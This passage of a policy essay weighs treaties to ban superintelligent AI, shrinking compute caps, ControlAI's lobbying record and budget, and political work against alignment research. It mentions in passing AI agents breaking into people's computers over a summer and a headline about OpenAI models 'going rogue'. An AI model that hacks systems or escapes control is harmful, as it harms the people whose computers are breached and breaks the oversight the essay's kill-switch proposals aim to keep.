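Casar answers those who want an international agreement first by saying that companies cannot be left to set limits by their own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reason to regulate, but it doesn't address what happens if China continues. Leahy and Alfour argue more convincingly that an uncontrollable superintelligence threatens the country that builds it as much as any other, so America loses nothing by giving it up. This argument works for ASI itself,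 but on existing models and chips Leahy and Alfour largely agree with Marcus.

On permanence, too, *A Narrow Path* is closer to Marcus than to the bill. It plans for a prohibition of at least 20 years, followed by powerful AI under human control. The main disagreement is over who builds that AI, since Aguirre's wording would let any developer who met the standard go ahead, while MAGIC would reserve that right for one institution.

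### Would rivals keep to a treaty?

Verification is easiest for very large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count chips at the factory, follow them to data centres and check how they are used there. Giftson also wanted oversight to begin with chip manufacturing. Leahy and Alfour would let rivals inspect America in return, so that nobody escalates because they wrongly fear somebody else is about to succeed.

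Detecting a violation is only useful if somebody acts on it. Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls on countries that build too many data centres, and sanctions or embargoes on those that automate too much of their economy or put general-purpose AI into military command. They also hold that states have a right to self-defence against a country that pursues ASI. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI accepts that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and that winning over unwilling countries would take "an expensive combination of carrots and sticks".

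A government's temptation to cheat depends on whether it thinks it could control a superintelligence. If it doesn't, it gains nothing by building one, and the treaty is mostly a way to reassure everyone else. But a government that expects to stay in control would give up the greatest advantage in history by complying. President Donald Trump took the second view at the United Nations in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejecting what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. So the treaty depends on leaders believing that control is out of reach, which many alignment researchers dispute.

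Even leaders who accept a treaty will want the most powerful AI it allows. Each country would have good reason to develop AI right up to the limit, where a small measurement error matters most.

Supporters of a ban often point to nuclear weapons. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a veteran of nuclear disarmament argues that political leaders have a duty to listen when the scientists building a technology warn that it threatens humanity's existence. The nuclear precedent gives some hope that enemies could agree to inspections. But states negotiated nuclear limits after everyone had seen what the bomb did, and new research can make AI easier to build in a way that it doesn't make uranium easier to enrich.

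### A cap that has to shrink

AI becomes easier to build as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute cap allows more capable systems every year. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* years. To keep that capability out of reach for 20 years, regulators would have to shrink the cap by a factor of 2^(20/*h*). If *h* is one year, the factor is about a million.

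Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen. They used models from 2012 to 2023, so the halving time may be shorter now. Leahy and Alfour cite the much-quoted fall in the cost of training a model like GPT-2, from about $43,000 to $73, but that drop reflects cheaper computing as well as better methods.

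The table starts from the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, could perform in a month. It assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Halving time (*h*) | Cap must shrink over 20 years by | Cap after 20 years | Chips needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | about 100 | 10²³ | 100 for a month |
| 14 months | about 145,000 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | one for two days |
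| 1 year | about 1 million | 10¹⁹ | one for seven hours |
| 8 months | about 1 billion | 10¹⁶ | one for 23 seconds |

The bottom row is unreliable as a forecast because there must be some limit to how little compute a capable system needs, and a ban would slow research, since many discoveries come from experiments on large clusters. Some past improvements also helped mainly with very large training runs. But the top row shows that even if a ban made algorithmic progress more than four times slower than Epoch AI's estimate, by the end a violator would need only about a hundred of today's chips, which would fit in a few rooms.

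Discoveries also spread quickly. About four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, university researchers added similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, because monitoring large data centres does little to stop algorithms from improving.

The ban on AI improving AI helps here, and may be the most valuable of the four conditions. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. This measures capability and doesn't convert directly into *h*, but stopping such use would probably lengthen *h*. The ban would not stop people from finding better methods themselves.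 A cap on compute can therefore last several years, but to last 20 it would also need limits on research by humans.

### Two other plans

MIRI accepts that consequence. In 2025 its researchers argued for first building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, and then using it. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and supervise any cluster larger than 16 H100s. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The low limits leave more room for algorithms to improve before a violation becomes easy to hide. But the research ban would require governments to police what scientists study and publish, which is far more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to verify.

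The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published a gentler alternative in July 2026. Its "AI 2040: Plan A" gives a year-by-year account, up to 2040, of a slowdown that countries can verify, and more than a dozen supplements cover how to carry it out. *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. The group offers the plan as a minimum standard that voters can use to judge whether a politician who wants to ban data centres has thought as far ahead.

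A slowdown requires less of rival states than a 20-year prohibition, because they can keep advancing, and it lets alignment researchers work on stronger systems as they appear. Leahy would answer that continued progress leads to somebody learning to build unsafe systems before anyone learns to build safe ones. A slowdown also needs governments to judge repeatedly whether the next step is safe, and a single mistake could be catastrophic. ControlAI's ban spares them most of those judgments for 20 years, provided they can agree on where to set the limit and keep lowering it.

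## Is political work a better use of money and careers than alignment research?

A treaty against artificial superintelligence (ASI) requires governments that want one, and ControlAI tries to persuade them through its Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). Campaigners first design policies against ASI and the technologies that lead to it. They then explain the danger to everyone involved in democratic decisions, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. ControlAI says any citizen or organisation can carry out the plan independently.

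ControlAI runs its political work in Britain much like a sales operation. Advisers write to parliamentarians they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting, and ask them to support a written statement. Later they ask supporters to speak publicly about extinction risk, and some supporters go on to propose amendments or bills. Staff count how many people reach each stage and try to raise the numbers. ControlAI thinks the method suits new graduates because they can use these counts to judge their progress without rare political talent.

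### Why $50 million a year?

ControlAI puts the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. It believes the main obstacle is ignorance. It argues that governments seldom take bold positions on their own and instead respond to colleagues, legislators, the press and voters. Awareness of the extinction risk specifically therefore has to spread throughout society, because people who merely dislike AI will settle for half-measures.

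The money would pay for about 18 advisers to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. ControlAI could also match its British effort in every other G7 country and the European Union. It would spend about $16 million on advertising, aiming for two billion views in the United States, ten times the current number.

The estimated budget is small for a national campaign. ControlAI says Americans spent roughly $400 million on abortion campaigns in 2024, and it expects to need less because almost nobody wants to die, so few people will fight back. But most opponents of a ban think the risk of extinction is small, or that losing to China is worse, and some have a lot of money. Miotti cites nearly $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025, and a political fund that has raised more than $125 million to oppose candidates who favour regulation.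 He says his estimate allows for growing opposition of this kind.

ControlAI admits that its percentages come mostly from gut feeling. It lists six things that have to go right, including that superintelligence becomes a top-ten political issue in America and two or three other major countries, and that China either joins the ban or faces a coalition strong enough to deter it. For the overall chance to be 10%, each of the six needs about a 68% chance once the earlier ones have held, which looks optimistic for the condition about China.

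If the figures are right, the first $50 million a year buys ten percentage points at $5 million each, and the next $450 million buys twenty at $22.5 million each. A donor who accepts ControlAI's reasoning should therefore be much more eager to fund the first stage than the second.

### What has the campaign achieved?

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed the British statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three advisers gathered the signatures in sixteen months, and roughly half of the lawmakers they briefed signed.

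Signing a ControlAI campaign statement commits a lawmaker to rather little. Supporters let ControlAI display their names and faces. Those who sign the *Campaign Statement* for Britain agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. They don't promise to vote for any bill, and the text doesn't mention a ban. The *Campaign Statement* for Germany is stronger and calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

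Parliament has also begun to discuss the subject, with two debates in the Lords in January 2026. Lord Fairfax opened the 8 January debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). On 18 March a cross-party group of MPs proposed NC12, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help.

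In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government refused. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. On 19 November Ben Lake, another supporter of the bill, led a debate on regulating advanced AI, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

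In Canada, one ControlAI employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and several parliamentary hearings followed. By August 2026, more than 30 Canadian lawmakers had given their support, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. In the United States, staff have met 18 members of Congress and briefed more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI has also helped people send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. It is one of several groups backing the Kill Switch Act. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Lieu's House office, describes the act as a way for the government to intervene quickly when an AI system runs out of control.

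### How good is the evidence?

In the most detailed evaluation, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, lgonza and a colleague concluded that ControlAI's outreach to lawmakers was probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They took their figures from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. They disclosed all of this and invited criticism.

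The evaluation compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. Three of those used other measures (voters' pledges, councillors' pledges, and membership of parliamentary groups built up over 40 years), and a fourth was a caucus that Conservative insiders built over 15 years. The table shows the other four, with monthly rates calculated from the evaluation's totals.

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Per month |
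|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all signatories | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | about 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 signatures on a Commons motion | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 |

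Compared with other campaigns, ControlAI's number of supporters looks exceptional if peers and members of the devolved legislatures are included, but ordinary if only MPs count. The evaluators reasonably reply that politicians already knew about the other causes, whereas hardly any had heard of superintelligence. For example, Boris Johnson joined the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, when polls already showed that 61% of the public wanted a referendum.

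Some of the claimed handicaps are doubtful, though. According to the evaluation, ControlAI started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. But *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, ControlAI's own account, dates the first briefings to September 2024, which makes the period twenty months. ControlAI had also run three earlier campaigns, and Leahy had addressed the House of Lords in September 2023. The American figures conflict too, with ControlAI saying its 18 meetings with members of Congress took five months and the evaluators saying nine.

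Even an accurate count of signatures is weak evidence that the risk of extinction has fallen. A backbencher gives up almost nothing by signing, and ministers make the decisions. The evaluators counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against about one with ControlAI. For the signatures to reduce the risk, Britain would still have to adopt a policy, a treaty would have to follow, and the treaty would have to work. The Big Ask campaign did lead to the Climate Change Act of 2008, but ControlAI itself uses environmentalism as a warning, because it thinks the movement made its cause famous and still failed to achieve its goals.

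The September letter is better evidence than the statement. More than 70 signatories explicitly asked for a ban, compared with the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. Many supporters seem to have meant it. It is unclear how far ControlAI persuaded them, since AI agents had been breaking into other people's computers all summer, and that may also have influenced them.

### Would it work in Washington?

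One reader of ControlAI's budget post wanted at least 90% of its growth to be in the United States. He thought a ban would be "US-led or bust" because American voters ignore politics abroad and Congress mostly derides even the EU's AI Act. ControlAI answered that 60% of the advertising and most of the new policy staff would be American. It also argued that two or three highly motivated middle powers could start negotiations that the United States would later take over.

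Miotti also replies that each success makes the next one easier. The British advisers began with nothing, but those in Canada, Germany and America could tell lawmakers that dozens of British politicians already took the danger seriously, and new staff inherit a briefing that colleagues have improved every week. The Canadian results support him to some extent. But Canada is a parliamentary democracy with no leading AI company to protect, while America has most of them and a president who wants to win the race to superintelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill shows that an American politician will now propose a ban, but not that British signatures had anything to do with it.

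### Are quiet reformers lying?

In 2023 Leahy and Gabe Alfour published "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", an attack on how AI safety researchers talk in public. They had met many people who privately thought AGI development should stop but considered this infeasible. These people advocated something milder without mentioning what they wanted. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably left others with false beliefs.

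Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Safety researchers openly endorsed these policies but said little about a moratorium. Politicians then told Leahy and Alfour that they were a minority even among people worried about AI, and companies could present a moratorium as extreme.

One reader objected that a person may want a minimum wage of $20 but campaign for $15 because it can pass, without deceiving anyone. Similarly, a researcher can think that a perfect society would stop scaling AI and that scaling policies are the best available option in ours. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreed that people who hide their views make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but thought the accusation of lying was wrong. She used to make a similar complaint, but became more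 sympathetic to people working inside government after moving to Washington. Researchers who stay at AI companies also have a practical defence, because some experiments need the newest models and enormous computing resources, and a person who publicly denounces the company may lose access to both.

Alfour was not persuaded. In *On lies and liars* he called it disappointing that readers had defended themselves by saying that lies of omission are not lies. But ControlAI's own practice supports the reader who used the minimum wage example. Its British statement calls only for regulation, and this is honest because ControlAI says openly that it wants a ban. Leahy and Alfour can fairly condemn the silence, and their case against it has become stronger. ControlAI reports that most of the lawmakers it met had never heard anyone explain extinction risk, and about half signed once somebody did. Speaking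 frankly evidently damages credibility less than the quiet reformers feared, at least in Britain.

A critic on LessWrong made the same charge against ControlAI, accusing its leaders of deceptively blurring extinction risk with other complaints about AI. Miotti replied with a list of public statements about extinction going back to 2023 and asked the critic for sources. ControlAI defends an early campaign against deepfakes as sincere and says it has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024.

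### The case for a technical career

Someone who is excellent at machine learning may be a mediocre lobbyist, and ControlAI's success with inexperienced staff suggests that many people could do its jobs. Far fewer people can invent a way to detect deception in a model. A ban would also need technical people to design the capability tests, compute limits and inspections that existing proposals leave vague.

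Technical evidence also reaches politicians whom campaigners don't. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) showing that the length of hacking tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute also warned in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models. Prime Minister Andy Burnham read part of the letter to MPs on 30 November, the day after he received it. He called that day "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

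In *Reflections on AISI*, the institute's departing chief scientist says he left DeepMind expecting to give up technical work for policy advice. He now calls that "a bad take". He thinks safety teams at companies try a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that independent researchers might find the ones that work. At the institute he saw research shape important policy choices, and in his first days there he helped get the technical wording right in the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies. He recommends such jobs to people early in their careers who want to do both technical and policy work. His account undermines the choice Leahy and his colleagues present between political work and alignment research, since their real target is alignment research inside companies that are racing.

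Alignment research is also insurance against the political plan failing. ControlAI itself estimates that its $50 million plan has about a 90% chance of failure, and if it does fail, any protection people have will come largely from the alignment methods that exist by then. Even a successful ban would only postpone the need for those methods.

### Where do AI safety leaders want more investment?

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. The organisers asked them to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Their top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety, which ranked tenth of 14.

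This supports moving some effort towards politics, but the organisers chose whom to invite, and one critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. The question was also about additional resources, so a respondent could consider technical research vital but think it already had enough. Respondents who favoured advocacy did not necessarily favour an ASI ban. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI seizing power, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Respondents overall were much keener to spend more on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

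In their papers for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field has a greater shortage of talented people than of money. ControlAI says that it is itself short of money. If both claims are right, the case for choosing politics over alignment research is stronger for donors than for skilled researchers.

### When does more time beat faster research?

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose researchers solve alignment if their rate of progress, *r*, multiplied by the years available before superintelligence, *T*, reaches the difficulty of the problem, *D*:

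*r* × *T* ≥ *D*

| Plan | *r* | *T* | Hardest problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Raise research by a fifth | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Double research | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Win a 20-year ban | 5 | 26 | 130 |

If *D* is 100, only the ban works, but if *D* is 50, doubling research is enough, and that doesn't require persuading China.

Nobody knows *D*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it lies between 30 and 60 and a 30% chance that it lies between 60 and 130, with every value inside each range equally likely. People succeed anyway if *D* is below 30 and fail anyway if it is above 130. Doubling research then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. A ban that was certain to pass would add 50 points, but a campaign with a 10% chance of winning one adds 5. The campaign would need a 40% chance of winning to do as well as doubling research.

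The ranking changes again if money buys less research. A one-fifth increase in research helps only if *D* lies between 30 and 36, so it adds 4 points, and a campaign needs an 8% chance to match it. ControlAI's 10% would be enough. If Leahy is right that alignment research speeds up AI, the extra work might also shorten *T* from six years to five. The total would then be 6 × 5 = 30, the same as without the extra research, so there would be no gain.

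A ban could also slow research, because researchers would not have stronger systems to study. If *r* fell to 3, researchers could solve problems only up to 78 in the 26 years, and a 10% chance of a ban would be worth less than 3 points. With a smaller political victory, such as a two-year delay, researchers working at the present rate could solve problems up to 40. A campaign for that delay would need more than a 60% chance of success to beat the 4 points from research.
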